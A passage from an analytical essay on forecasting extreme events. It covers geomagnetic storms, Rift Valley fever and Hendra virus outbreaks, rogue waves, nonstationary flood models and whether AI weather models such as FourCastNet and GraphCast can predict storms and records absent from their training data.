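It is also somewhat unclear what the model is supposed to predict. Its formula contains a date, T, but Sornette now argues that forecasters should diagnose instability rather than predict exact outcomes. That aim is sensible, since a doctor can identify a patient at risk of a heart attack without knowing the day it will happen. But a warning without a deadline can't be proven wrong, so if a market crashes five years after a forecaster calls it unstable, critics and supporters can both claim to have been right.

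### Forecasts from wider conditions

Economic data explain market returns in the same month much better than they predict later returns. Cutler and colleagues used earlier values of economic variables such as dividends, interest rates and inflation to explain monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 1985. These values explained less than 5% of the variance. When the researchers added values from the same month, the share rose to between 14% and 29%, depending on how many earlier months they included. This is roughly what efficient-market theory predicts, because investors have already reacted to what they knew beforehand.

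The result doesn't rule out forecasting crashes from outside data, since it concerns average returns and most months are ordinary. In the earlier example of calm and stressed days, knowing tomorrow's conditions did not improve a forecast of the average return, but it removed 53% of the uncertainty about a move beyond 10.

The same caution applies to leverage. Baker and colleagues cite earlier work by William Schwert, who found that total leverage was correlated with market volatility but explained little of how volatility changed over time. This suggests that leverage is a poor guide to everyday volatility, but it could still matter a great deal when borrowing is extreme, since such periods are too rare to affect the correlation much.

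Data from outside a market sometimes give a clear warning. Newspapers in 18 countries other than the United States attributed 38% of the large daily moves in their own stock markets between 1980 and 2020 to US developments. Asian exchanges open after the US market has closed, so someone who has watched a crash in New York can forecast a fall in Tokyo a few hours ahead. This forecast is useful to a regulator but much less useful to an investor, who can rarely profit from it because prices in Tokyo usually adjust as soon as trading begins.

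Past prices alone can also help predict market moves caused by outside news. Baker and colleagues found that after stock prices fell 20% over three months, a large upward move due to news about monetary policy or government spending became five times as likely. Central banks and governments respond to falling markets, and their response then moves the market. There was no similar pattern after booms, so past prices gave no comparable warning of sudden falls caused by policy.

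## Natural hazards driven from outside

Some natural hazards are easier to separate from their environment than markets are, because in a market, prices, investors and the economy all affect one another. The Sun disturbs Earth's magnetic field, but the field has no effect on the Sun. Similarly, rain affects the spread of a mosquito-borne virus, but the virus has no effect on the rain. When the influence runs only one way, a forecaster can test how well the system's own record predicts extreme events and how much outside measurements add.

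### Magnetic storms

The solar wind is a constant stream of charged particles and magnetic field from the Sun. It sometimes transfers a lot of energy to Earth's magnetic field, causing a geomagnetic storm that can disrupt satellites and power grids. The Dst index, which measures these storms, is near zero in quiet times and falls below −100 nanotesla in an intense storm. If we treat Earth's magnetic field as the system, past Dst values are its own data and the solar wind is its environment.

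The simplest forecast from the record assumes that Dst will stay where it is. *Dynamic Time Warping as a New Evaluation for Dst Forecast* (2020) uses this as the baseline that a better model has to beat. A formula in *Classification of Enhanced Geoeffectiveness Resulting from High-Speed Solar Wind Streams* (2024) helps to explain where it fails:

dD/dt = Q(t) − D/τ

D is Dst corrected for solar wind pressure, Q is the effect of the energy that the wind supplies, and τ is the time over which a disturbance decays. Suppose τ is 8 hours. If D is −200 when the supply stops, it will be about −121 four hours later and −74 after eight, so a forecaster can predict the recovery from the record alone. Before a storm, however, D is close to zero regardless of how Q is about to change, so the record is little help in predicting the storm.

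In *Regression modeling method of space weather prediction*, Parnowski (2009) used 44 years of hourly data to measure how long Dst stays correlated with its past values. The correlation stayed above the chance level for about 2,000 hours, or 12 weeks. But in such a long record, a correlation of just over 0.015 passes this test and explains only 0.02% of the variance. Parnowski concluded that past values alone were not sufficient to predict Dst. With solar wind data added, forecasts up to six hours ahead had a correlation of about 0.9 with the actual values. Most of the hours were quiet, though, so this figure is a poor guide to how well the method predicts the start of a storm.

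The solar wind data come from spacecraft near the L1 point, about 1.5 million kilometers from Earth toward the Sun. A wind of 400 kilometers per second covers that distance in about an hour. *Real-time prediction of two geomagnetic storms using Solar Orbiter* (Davies, Weiler and colleagues, 2025) gives a warning time of 10 to 80 minutes, depending on the wind's speed.

The worst geomagnetic storms come from coronal mass ejections, huge clouds of particles and magnetic field that the Sun throws out. With telescopes, astronomers can see these clouds leave the Sun days before they reach Earth, but the images don't reliably show which way the magnetic field inside them points. A southward field can connect with Earth's field and let energy in, while a northward field has a much weaker effect. At present forecasters learn the direction only when the cloud passes over a spacecraft. Predictions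 of the arrival time are also still wrong by about 10 hours on average, and Davies and colleagues report no improvement in a decade.

To get more warning, forecasters therefore need a spacecraft closer to the Sun. In the table, 1 au is the distance from Earth to the Sun.

| Spacecraft | Distance from Earth towards the Sun | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors at L1 | 0.01 au | 10 to 80 minutes |
| STEREO-A, 2022–2024 | 0.01 to 0.06 au | Typically 2.6 hours more than L1 |
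| Planned missions such as Europe's HENON | 0.1 to 0.2 au | Several hours for the fastest clouds, 10 to 20 for slow ones |
| Solar Orbiter, March 2024 | 0.5 to 0.6 au | 4.3 and 15.3 hours before the cloud reached L1 |

*Investigating potential benefits of future sub-L1 missions with STEREO-A* (Weiler, Davies and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures for STEREO-A, a NASA spacecraft that happened to pass between Earth and the Sun. The spacecraft's warning was not dependable, because eight of the 32 clouds that both it and the L1 monitors detected reached L1 first, one by 20 hours. STEREO-A was up to 15 degrees to one side of the Sun-Earth line, and different parts of a cloud can arrive at different times. In the months when its position best matched the planned missions, all five clouds reached it first, by 3 to 7 hours.

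Weiler and colleagues then used the STEREO-A data to model the magnetic disturbance at Earth continuously. They identified 26 of the 47 storms, including 82% of the intense ones. The modeled storms usually peaked too late, and more than half were too strong.

The strongest geomagnetic storm since 2003 occurred during this period, in May 2024. Weiler (2024), in *First observations of a geomagnetic superstorm with a sub-L1 monitor*, found that the shock wave reached STEREO-A 2.57 hours before L1, and that a model using the STEREO-A data underestimated the storm's peak strength by only 8%. But Davies and colleagues cite another analysis of the same storm, in which STEREO-A and a spacecraft at L1 measured magnetic fields different enough to imply quite different storm strengths. *Monitoring the Solar Wind Before It Reaches L1* (2025) leaves open how many spacecraft a reliable warning would need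 and where they should be.

Davies and colleagues made the Solar Orbiter forecasts in real time, which makes them more impressive in one respect. They predicted the strength of two storms 33.9 and 10.3 hours before the peaks. But when the spacecraft is far from Earth, a cloud has more time to expand, turn or collide with other material before reaching Earth. Two storms are also too few to estimate a hit rate.

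Magnetic storms are the best example so far of events whose predictive information lies in the environment. For the start of a storm, I(E; X) is close to zero, and almost everything a forecaster can learn comes from Z. But Z provides only as much warning time as the solar wind takes to travel from the spacecraft to Earth, plus the few hours that Earth's field takes to respond.

### Rift Valley fever

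Rift Valley fever is a viral disease that kills livestock and people in Africa. Between outbreaks, the virus survives in the eggs of *Aedes* mosquitoes. When heavy rain floods the ground where the eggs lie, infected mosquitoes hatch and bite livestock. If the water remains long enough, *Culex* mosquitoes multiply and spread the virus further. If the system is the disease, its own data are the case counts, which may stay close to zero until shortly before an outbreak, but satellites can observe the rain.

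Heavy rain in East Africa often follows unusually warm water in the Pacific and the western Indian Ocean by one to two months, according to the Microbiology Society's *On the Horizon*. *Surveillance of Arthropod Vector-Borne Infectious Diseases Using Remote Sensing Techniques* describes earlier work in which sea temperatures and satellite measurements of vegetation could be used together to forecast the disease up to five months ahead.

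In September 2006, a monitoring system based on sea temperatures, rainfall and vegetation produced a warning of Rift Valley fever in East Africa. Anyamba, Linthicum and colleagues (2010) report in *Prediction, Assessment of the Rift Valley Fever Activity* that the first human case came 11 weeks later in Kenya and 18 weeks later in Tanzania. The gap was 16 weeks for an outbreak in Sudan the following year.

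Other accounts of the 2006 warning give a shorter lead time, partly because they start counting later. Kaplan (2007), in *Model Successfully Predicts Rift Valley Fever Outbreak*, reports that the UN's food agency was warned in October. *Prediction of a Rift Valley fever outbreak* (2009), the team's first account, gives two to six weeks, about the time between the start of Kenya's response in November and the first human cases. The most useful comparison is with the 1997–98 outbreak. Anyamba and colleagues estimate that the warning let countries prepare and respond about two months earlier than they had then.

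The warnings were less accurate about where the disease would appear. According to Universe Today's *NASA Study Predicted Outbreak of Deadly Virus*, 64% of the 1,088 cases in Kenya, Somalia and Tanzania fell inside the areas marked as at risk, and the rest were within 30 miles of one. In later outbreaks, the share inside those areas was 50% in Sudan, 23% in Madagascar and 20% in southern Africa.

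These shares are hard to judge without knowing how much of each region was marked. If half the population lived in marked areas, about half the cases would fall inside them by chance. The shares also don't show how many marked areas stayed free of disease, so they give no false-alarm rate.

Anyamba and colleagues offer several reasons for the misses. Some clinics recorded cases up to 100 kilometers from where the patient was infected, and people moved infected animals into irrigated areas with many mosquitoes. The map of places where an outbreak was possible also relied mostly on experience in East Africa, and conditions elsewhere can be quite different. Caminade, Ndione and colleagues (2014), in *Rift Valley Fever Outbreaks in Mauritania and Related Environmental Conditions*, found that at least a week without rain came before each of four outbreaks in Mauritania. So even where the information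 is in the environment, forecasters may have to learn what to look for in each region.

### Hendra virus

Hendra virus passes from fruit bats to horses in Australia, and occasionally from horses to people. It has killed 75% of the horses and 57% of the people known to have caught it. Eby, Peel and colleagues (2022), in *Pathogen spillover driven by rapid changes in bat ecology*, collected 25 years of data on the bats and found a chain of causes that takes about three years:

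1. A strong El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific, changes the weather in eastern Australia.
2. In the next winter or spring, the trees that the bats depend on fail to flower, and the bats go hungry. They split into small groups and feed near farms and towns.
3. In the following winter, hungry bats near horse paddocks pass on the virus, unless the forests flower well enough to draw them away.

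*Climate Anomalies and Spillover of Bat-Borne Viral Diseases* also links Hendra outbreaks to the Pacific climate cycle but finds a lag of only seven months, so the timing is not settled.

Eby and colleagues built a statistical model of this chain to predict whether each year would have a cluster of at least three spillovers from bats to horses. In cross-validation, which tests a model on years left out of its training data, it was right about all 25 years. They also predicted each year from 2013 to 2021 using only earlier data on the virus and the bats. The predicted risk was high in 2013 and 2017 and low in the other seven years, which matched what happened. Picking two of the nine years at random would have had a 1 in 36 chance of doing as well. This test is weaker than a forecast published in advance, because the researchers developed the model after seeing what happened.

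The model's prediction also depends on whether the forests flower in winter, which nobody can predict a year ahead. After the food shortage of 2019, the model predicted a cluster in 2020 unless the forests flowered well that winter. They flowered in July and no cluster occurred, so an alarm issued in 2019 from the shortage alone would have been false.

The connection between food and disease has changed. Food shortages occurred throughout the 25 years, but none before about 2003 led to a known spillover. Until then, the bats returned to their nomadic life once a shortage ended. As people cleared more forest, the bats began to stay near farms permanently. A forecaster in 2002 with perfect data on climate and food would have found no link with Hendra virus, and would have missed the clusters that followed.

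### Rogue waves

A rogue wave is at least 2 or 2.2 times the significant wave height, depending on the definition. Significant wave height is four times the standard deviation of the sea's surface level. Researchers have tried to forecast individual rogue waves a few minutes ahead and to estimate the probability of one from the state of the sea.

In *Prediction of freak waves from buoy measurements*, Breunung and Balachandran (2024) trained a neural network to predict from 20 minutes of a single buoy's measurements whether a rogue wave would follow. At a lead time of one minute, with a threshold of 2.2, the hit rate was 77% and the false-alarm rate about 25%. The share of correct forecasts fell only from 76% to 73% when the lead time rose to five minutes. The network did equally well at three buoys not used in training, one of them more than 900 kilometers from any other buoy.

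Those tests used equal numbers of recordings with and without a rogue wave. Breunung and Balachandran then added 2.8 million ordinary recordings, so that only 0.14% came before a rogue wave, as in the real ocean. The network's hit rate and false-alarm rate carried over, and they conclude that its performance did too. But a quarter of the 2.8 million ordinary recordings set off false alarms. That makes 700,000 false alarms against 2,902 hits, or about 240 for every hit. An alarm raises the chance of a rogue wave from 0.14% to about 0.4%, and by the entropy formula the forecasts remove about 8% of the uncertainty.

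Häfner, Gemmrich and Jochum (2021), in *Real-world rogue wave probabilities*, took the second approach, with more than a billion waves from 158 buoys. The best guide to the risk was the crest-trough correlation, r, which measures how closely the height of a crest matches the depth of the trough beside it. When r is low, a high crest often has a shallow trough next to it, so the total height is less extreme. When r is high, a high crest usually comes with a deep trough. In a standard theory, the chance that a wave is more than k times the significant height is

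exp[−4k² / (1 + r)]

For k = 2, the calculated chance is about 1 in 43,000 if r is 0.5, 1 in 7,200 if r is 0.8, and 1 in 3,000 in the limit where r is 1. The measured chance ranged from about 1 in 33,000 to 1 in 5,000. *Generation mechanism and prediction of an observed extreme rogue wave* reports a similar range for two buoys, from 1 in 110,000 to 1 in 16,000.

In *Machine-Guided Discovery of a Real-World Rogue Wave Model* (2023), the same three researchers trained a neural network on r and four other properties of the sea, then looked for a simple equation that gave nearly the same predictions. The largest part of that equation, −12 + 3.8r, nearly matches the standard theory near r = 1. At buoys outside the training data, the predicted probabilities closely matched how often rogue waves occurred, and ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 3,000. If a wave passes every ten seconds, that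 is about one rogue wave every 12 days in the safest seas and one every eight hours in the most dangerous.

The two approaches may have more in common than they seem to. Breunung and Balachandran compared recordings from before rogue waves with recordings from the same buoy at random times, when the sea was often in a different state. A network that had only learned to recognize dangerous seas would therefore score well, and its accuracy would fall slowly with lead time because the state of the sea changes slowly. The result doesn't show that the network can predict an individual rogue wave.

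Past extremes in the sea surface are a poor guide to rogue waves. Häfner and colleagues found that kurtosis, a measure of how often the surface reaches extreme levels, had little predictive value once as few as three waves separated the measurements from the wave to be forecast. Many researchers have used kurtosis as a warning sign, but a rogue wave itself raises the kurtosis, so those who included the wave in the calculation mistook an effect for a cause.

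Häfner and colleagues calculated r from the movements of the same buoy. If the system is the water level at the buoy, both forecasts therefore use only the system's own record, even the one based on the state of the sea. The environment consists of the winds, the currents and the shape of the seabed. Häfner and colleagues did not have enough data on these, but they expect them to matter little on average and a great deal in some places, such as those with strong currents. Breunung and Balachandran suggest adding wind speed to their network, which would directly test I(E; Z | X).

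Wind makes the waves, so weather services can use wind data to forecast the state of the sea before the waves arrive. Adlershof's *Ocean rogue waves* suggests that forecasters may soon predict the "rogueness" of the ocean hours or days in advance, although individual waves may remain unpredictable. Such a forecast would help a captain choose a route, but it wouldn't tell them when a rogue wave will hit the ship.

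*Ocean rogue waves and their phase space dynamics* (Birkholz, Brée and colleagues, 2016) models the sea as a sum of simple waves with random timing. No rogue waves appeared in this model when fewer than ten waves overlapped. Above that number they became increasingly likely, so winds could influence the risk by changing how many waves overlap.

The year before, Birkholz and three colleagues had compared rogue waves in the ocean with extreme flashes of light in an optical fiber and in a laser beam that had broken up into many strands. SPIE's *Rogue waves* explains that the flashes in the fiber showed no predictability, while the other two systems showed clear signs of it. The team had expected all three to be predictable or none, because all three had far more extreme events than a bell curve would allow. The fiber amplifies quantum noise, which is truly random, so its flashes can't be forecast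 even with an exact equation for the light. In the laser beam with many strands, a short period of unusual order often came before an extreme flash.

A heavy tail therefore doesn't show whether anyone can predict the events in it. Even when events are predictable in principle, predicting them may be of little practical use. MBI (2015), the Berlin institute where the team worked, said forecasts of ocean rogue waves might give only a last-second warning.

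### How an outside variable enters an extreme value model

The forecasts above are for the next few minutes or months. Engineers designing a flood wall need to know how often extreme floods will occur over several decades, and it is much less clear that outside data help with this.

In the extreme value models described earlier, the spread σ of the excesses over a threshold is a fixed number. To include an outside variable z, such as sea temperature, the analyst can let σ change with it:

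σ = e^(a + bz)

Here z is measured in standard deviations from its average, and the analyst estimates a and b from the record. If b is zero, z has no effect. The analyst can also let the number of excesses per year or the shape parameter ξ depend on z.

The river in the earlier example passes its threshold once a year on average. With σ at 0.5 meters and ξ at zero, 1% of the excesses are larger than 2.3 meters. If b is 0.2 and z is two standard deviations above average, σ rises to 0.75 meters and the share of excesses larger than 2.3 meters rises to 4.6%, an increase that a model without z would miss.

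But the analyst doesn't know b and may have only 30 years of data, with about 30 excesses. The typical error in b is then 1/√30, or 0.18, which is almost as large as b. Suppose z has no effect, so the true chance is 1% whatever its value. The 95% range of estimates from a model without z runs from about 1 in 720 to 1 in 25. If the analyst includes z, the range for a year in which z is 2 runs from about 1 in 28,000 to 1 in 8, which makes the estimate nearly useless in the conditions that z was added for.

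As a rough rule, including z improves the estimate of σ only if b is larger than 1/√n, where n is the number of excesses. Leaving z out causes an average squared error of b² in the logarithm of σ, while estimating b adds an average of 1/n. One standard deviation of z therefore has to change σ by more than about 20% with 30 excesses, or about 6% with 300.

### Is stationarity dead?

Often the added variable is time, because the odds of a flood may change with the climate. Some hydrologists have declared that stationarity is dead. According to *Risks from dismissing stationarity*, their two main reasons are that climate models project a future unlike the present and that many river records show upward or downward trends as they get longer.

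The paper disputes both. It objects that nobody has yet verified the recent projections of rainfall and river flow, and that in much longer records local trends are everywhere but change direction. A rise over 50 years may therefore be part of a slow natural swing, which is easy to mistake for a lasting change when each year resembles the one before. If the correlation between successive years is 0.5, for example, 50 years of data give only as much information about the average as 17 independent years.

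*Stationarity is undead* (2015), by Serinaldi and Kilsby, argues that the extra parameters in a more complex model add uncertainty to that already caused by a short record, and that the total may cancel out the benefit of the added complexity. Serinaldi and Kilsby recommend keeping stationary models for designing structures, provided that engineers allow for slow fluctuations when they state the uncertainty. This recommendation is compatible with a changing climate, because a model that wrongly assumes stationarity can still give better estimates than a more realistic one fitted to too little data.

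Their advice has a drawback, though. According to *Rapid evidence assessment of non stationarity in sources of UK flooding*, British estimates of extreme rainfall, river flows, waves and storm surges are all calculated by assuming stationarity. If the assumption is false, the estimates may be biased and flood defenses too low. A narrow uncertainty range around the wrong value can mislead engineers, who could at least see from a wide range that they don't know the answer.

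Average sea level is the one quantity that analysts in Britain don't routinely treat as stationary. This seems reasonable under the rough rule, because tide gauges measure the average level all the time, not just during extreme events, so analysts can estimate its trend far more accurately than a trend in rare floods. For similar reasons, the dispute hardly affects forecasts of magnetic storms. Forecasters measure the solar wind directly, know roughly how it acts on Earth's field, and have decades of hourly data. By contrast, an engineer designing a flood wall who uses sea temperature as z also has to predict it for the next 50 years.

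Analysts can reduce the problem by combining records from many places. *Recommendations for future research and practice on non stationarity in UK flooding* calls for methods that reduce the uncertainty of single-site estimates. Ten rivers with 30 excesses each would provide the 300 needed to detect a 6% effect, if z affected all ten in the same way and their floods were independent. Neighboring rivers often flood in the same storm, so the real gain would be smaller.

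## Events larger than any in the record

To predict a flood or storm larger than any in a system's record, a forecaster needs to know how the system behaves in conditions it has never been in. Measurements of the environment can't provide this by themselves, because they show current conditions but not how the system will respond to them. Records from similar systems elsewhere can sometimes provide this information.

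Records of other systems, like a system's equations, help a forecaster interpret the data they already have. This differs from how X and Z help in the entropy formula. For example, data from a 1997 Pacific typhoon may show how an Atlantic hurricane would develop in conditions that the Atlantic hasn't had since measurements began, but they don't show what conditions are like over the Atlantic this week.

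If yearly highs are independent and their distribution doesn't change over time, the chance that next year's high beats all of the previous n is 1/(n + 1), or about 2% after 50 years. How far a new record exceeds the old one depends on the tail of the distribution. If the tail follows a power law with exponent α, the chance that a new record is more than twice the old one is 2^(−α), which is 1 in 4 if α is 2 and 1 in 8 if α is 3.

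### Pooled flood records

Suppose 100 rivers have 50 years of data each. To compare large rivers with small ones, a forecaster divides each yearly flood by that river's average, which gives a pool of 5,000 scaled floods. If these are independent and follow the same distribution on every river, a given river has about a 2% chance of breaking its own record next year, but only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of beating every flood in the pool. So when a flood breaks a river's own record, there is about a 99% chance that another river has already had a larger flood relative to its average.

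If neighboring rivers flood together so often that the 100 provide only as much information as ten independent rivers, the 99% falls to about 90%. Most floods that surprise a town would still have a precedent elsewhere.

The outside assumption is that the rivers, once scaled, share a distribution. Suppose the river in the earlier flood example has a shape parameter ξ of 0.2, but the forecaster pools it with many rivers where ξ is −0.2. The pooled estimate of the once-a-century level is about 1.5 meters above the threshold, while the true level is 3.8 meters above it. This river passes that 1.5-meter level about once every ten years.

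### Training an AI weather model without strong storms

Researchers can test this kind of transfer directly with AI weather models, because they can choose which past weather to train a model on. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* "Gray swan" is their term for an event that is physically possible but absent from the training data. They used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats this step to forecast further ahead.

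The training data covered 1979 to 2015 and came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather. The team measured a storm's strength by its lowest air pressure at sea level, which is lower in stronger storms. In ERA5, tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above have pressures below roughly 988 hectopascals (hPa), and the team counted those below 970 hPa as Category 5. They made five versions of the data and trained five networks on each.

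| Training data | What the team left out | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random | A random 25% of the data, but no strong storms | About as good as with the full data |
| No strong storms | All times with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa, also 25% of the data | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| No strong Western Pacific storms | The same, but only for that region | Well below 970 hPa for many Western Pacific storms |
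| No strong North Atlantic storms | The same, but only for that region | Well below 970 hPa for many North Atlantic storms |

The test used 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, with 51 slightly different starting states for each. The networks trained without strong storms predicted some strengthening when they started a day before a storm passed 988 hPa, but the strengthening slowed sharply near that level. When they started a day after, they predicted that the storm would weaken, back towards the strengths in their training data. None of their 5,100 forecasts reached the lowest pressures observed. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

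Hurricane Lee in 2023 is an example. Nearly all the forecasts from networks with strong storms in their training data had Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. When those storms were left out of the training data, every forecast had Lee weakening at first and its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days.

The random version shows that a general shortage of data did not cause the failure. The networks trained without strong storms predicted ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms about as well as the others, so the usual scores would not have revealed the problem.

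The networks did much better when the strong storms from another ocean stayed in the training data. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the forecasts were about as good as those from the full data. The other forecasts were generally worse, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the networks had too few strong storms to learn from. This explanation is plausible for the Western Pacific, which accounts for about half of the strong storms, but less convincing for the North Atlantic, which accounts for only 9%, so differences between the oceans may also matter.

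### Unprecedented rain in Dubai

In April 2024 a storm brought 144 millimeters of rain to Dubai Airport in 24 hours, as much as normally falls in a year and a half, according to Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*. In ERA5, which gives lower values because it averages over large areas, the peak around Dubai was 60 millimeters in 12 hours, compared with a previous maximum of 33 millimeters since 1979.

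Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, predicted more than 50 millimeters of rain in Dubai five days ahead, although their training data contained only weaker rain near the city. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) consider two explanations in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*. The models may have extrapolated from the weaker rain near Dubai or learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, which the team calls translocation. The training data contained many such storms at similar latitudes, with up to 126 millimeters of rain in 12 hours.

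To find out, the team trained GraphCast further on data in which they had capped 12-hour rainfall at 30 millimeters for storms of the same type outside the Dubai area. They left Dubai's own data unchanged. The new model's forecast for Dubai fell to just over 30 millimeters. It still predicted the winds and pressures correctly, and its global accuracy hardly changed.

The experiment is good evidence that GraphCast's forecast for Dubai depended on data from other regions, but weaker evidence that the model can't extrapolate. The team lowered the rainfall but left the storms in the data, so the model learned that even very moist storms produce at most 30 millimeters. A model that was good at extrapolation might have learned the same false rule and applied it to Dubai. The cyclone experiment is more convincing on this point because the team removed the strong storms altogether.

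The university announced the Dubai research in October 2026 in the Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth's *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, a title broader than the evidence. Sun and colleagues also tested GraphCast on the five heaviest rainfalls from storms of this type between 2020 and 2023, each with at least 90 millimeters in 12 hours. Five days ahead, it predicted peaks of only 30 to 60 millimeters, even though its training data contained heavier rain. So a precedent elsewhere doesn't guarantee a good forecast. The team attributes part of the shortfall to smoothing, because neural networks tend to learn large-scale patterns better than small, intense ones.

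### Heat, cold and wind records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of every local weather record in 2018 and 2020, including 162,751 heat records in 2020. They defined records separately for each place and calendar month, relative to 1979–2017. GraphCast and two other AI models predicted these records less accurately than HRES, a physics-based model from the European weather center ECMWF, although most of them did better than HRES on ordinary days. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the previous record.

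Zhang and colleagues conclude that the AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, reply that the growing errors don't prove this. The AI models in that test each gave a single forecast and were trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes. Such forecasts fall further short of larger events even when they predict the average perfectly. But this doesn't fully explain the results, because HRES also did better than the AI models when Zhang and colleagues selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome.

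Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore tested four AI models that produce many possible forecasts, and compared them with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on land temperatures and winds in 2022. For heat, their main score is

∫ [F(z) − 1(x ≤ z)]² dz

over all temperatures z above the old record. F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be z or less, and 1(x ≤ z) is one if the actual temperature x was z or less and zero otherwise. Lower scores are better. Suppose the old record is 40 degrees and a forecast gives a 10% chance of 42 and a 90% chance of staying below 40. If the temperature reaches 42, the score is 1.62. If it stays below 40, the score is only 0.02, but there are far more days like this, so they can still dominate the average.

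Two days ahead, the AI models' average scores for heat, where lower is better, were 18 to 34% lower than the physics-based ensemble's. For temperatures that exceeded the old record by at least two standard deviations of the year-to-year variation in the local monthly maximum, they were 55 to 62% lower. Much of this improvement came from cases in which the temperature did not pass the threshold, so the result conflicts less with Zhang and colleagues than it seems to. The physics-based ensemble predicted these records about eight times too often. Such a record occurred in only 28 cases, and in those WeatherNext 2, one of the AI models, had an 18% larger error than the physics-based ensemble.

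The results for cold are better evidence that AI models can predict very large records. In the 203 cases where the temperature fell at least two standard deviations below the old record, all four AI models scored better than the physics-based ensemble in forecasts made two days ahead. WeatherNext 2's average score in these forecasts was about half the ensemble's (lower is better). For wind, the AI models' advantage often disappeared at longer lead times and larger margins.

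These findings don't settle whether AI models can extrapolate, because record weather in one place may be ordinary in another, as Van Velthoven and colleagues themselves point out. A temperature of 40 degrees may be unprecedented in one city, but the training data contain many such days from hotter places. A model may therefore predict a local record by extrapolating, by applying what it learned from other places, or both. Only experiments that remove the relevant events from the training data for every location can separate the two.

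Newer AI models still have trouble predicting the strength of cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN, an AI model that produces many possible forecasts, predicted storm positions better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, but underestimated their peak winds. The difference makes sense because ordinary large-scale winds largely determine a storm's path, while its peak strength may be very rare. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 journal papers and found that physics-based models still had the advantage for record-breaking events, though the evidence was narrower than for other extremes.

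Physics-based models rely on outside information too. Their equations of motion apply to air and water everywhere, and physicists have tested them on many other flows. The equations still apply when the weather passes a local record. But the models also approximate processes such as the formation of rain clouds, and Messori and colleagues warn that approximations that work well in most conditions may work less well in extreme ones.

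### Extrapolating from smaller events

If no other system has a suitable record, a forecaster can try to extrapolate from the system's own smaller events. Chang and Sapsis (2025), in *Extreme Event Aware (η-) Learning*, show why a model trained only on such events is likely to get the extremes wrong. They consider models that are more accurate in ordinary conditions than in extreme ones. If the data contain no extreme events, the distribution of sizes that such a model predicts must differ from the true one by at least a certain share of the model's net error in extreme conditions, however well it predicts ordinary events.

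Chang and Sapsis train the model to fit the observed events and also require the sizes it predicts to follow a distribution that the forecaster supplies. This distribution can come from theory or from a record that gives the sizes of events but not the conditions that produced them. The forecaster can also assume one, such as a standard extreme value distribution. Chang and Sapsis applied the method to five problems with no extreme events in the training data, including one on rainfall, and report that it can generate unprecedented events.

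The predicted size depends heavily on the supplied distribution, as a simple case shows. Suppose the size of an event always rises with one condition, x, which follows a bell curve. The data stop at x = 2.33, which x exceeds 1% of the time, and the event there has a size of 5. The forecaster wants to know the size at x = 3.09, which x exceeds 0.1% of the time. Because size rises with x, events exceed that size 0.1% of the time too. Under a power law with a tail exponent of 2, the size is 15.8, and with an exponent of 3 it is 10.8. Both answers fit the data perfectly, and estimates of the exponent are often wrong by 1.

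The method can still be useful, because it turns knowledge of how often extremes happen into a forecast of when they will happen. In the example, someone who knows the right exponent and measures x can predict the size of each event. With several conditions, the answer is less certain, because different combinations could produce the same distribution of sizes.

Other researchers generate unprecedented events without claiming to know how likely they are. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a weather model to search for small changes in its starting conditions that would turn it towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The altered storm followed a similar path to Sandy's, but its minimum pressure was more than 20 hPa lower. This result relies on an assumption from outside the record,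 that the weather model is accurate for such a storm.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) runs a test similar to the cyclone experiment on StormGen, an AI storm generator. StormGen's training data left out the 96 storms with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen then generated 32 versions of each missing storm, and many went beyond the most extreme combinations in its training data.

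This result doesn't show that StormGen could have predicted which storms would become extreme, because the test gave it the first rainfall of each missing storm and an instruction to produce an extreme one. The apparent extrapolation may also come from combining durations and intensities that each occurred separately in the training data. That would be easier than producing an intensity that had never occurred.

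### When another system is similar enough

Another system's record helps only if that system responds to the same conditions in the same way and has already been in the conditions that are new here. That is, P(E | x) must be the same in both systems for the relevant conditions x, but x can be common in one and unknown in the other. Before the Dubai flood, for example, strong southerly winds and very humid air had each occurred in the area, but they had never combined there to carry so much moisture north, although they had done so elsewhere at similar latitudes.

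Events of the same size aren't necessarily similar in this sense. In the cyclone study, the data without strong tropical storms still contained many storms from outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help the networks predict Category 5 cyclones. Pressure and wind are related differently in the two kinds of storm. Heat from condensing water vapor drives a tropical cyclone, and its strongest winds are near the center. Contrasts between warm and cold air drive most storms at higher latitudes, where a very low pressure often comes with fairly weak winds.

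Two systems with the same name are not necessarily similar. The Rift Valley fever maps, based mostly on East Africa, captured a much smaller share of cases in Madagascar and southern Africa than in East Africa. A system can also stop resembling its own past, as happened with Hendra virus once the bats began to stay near farms.

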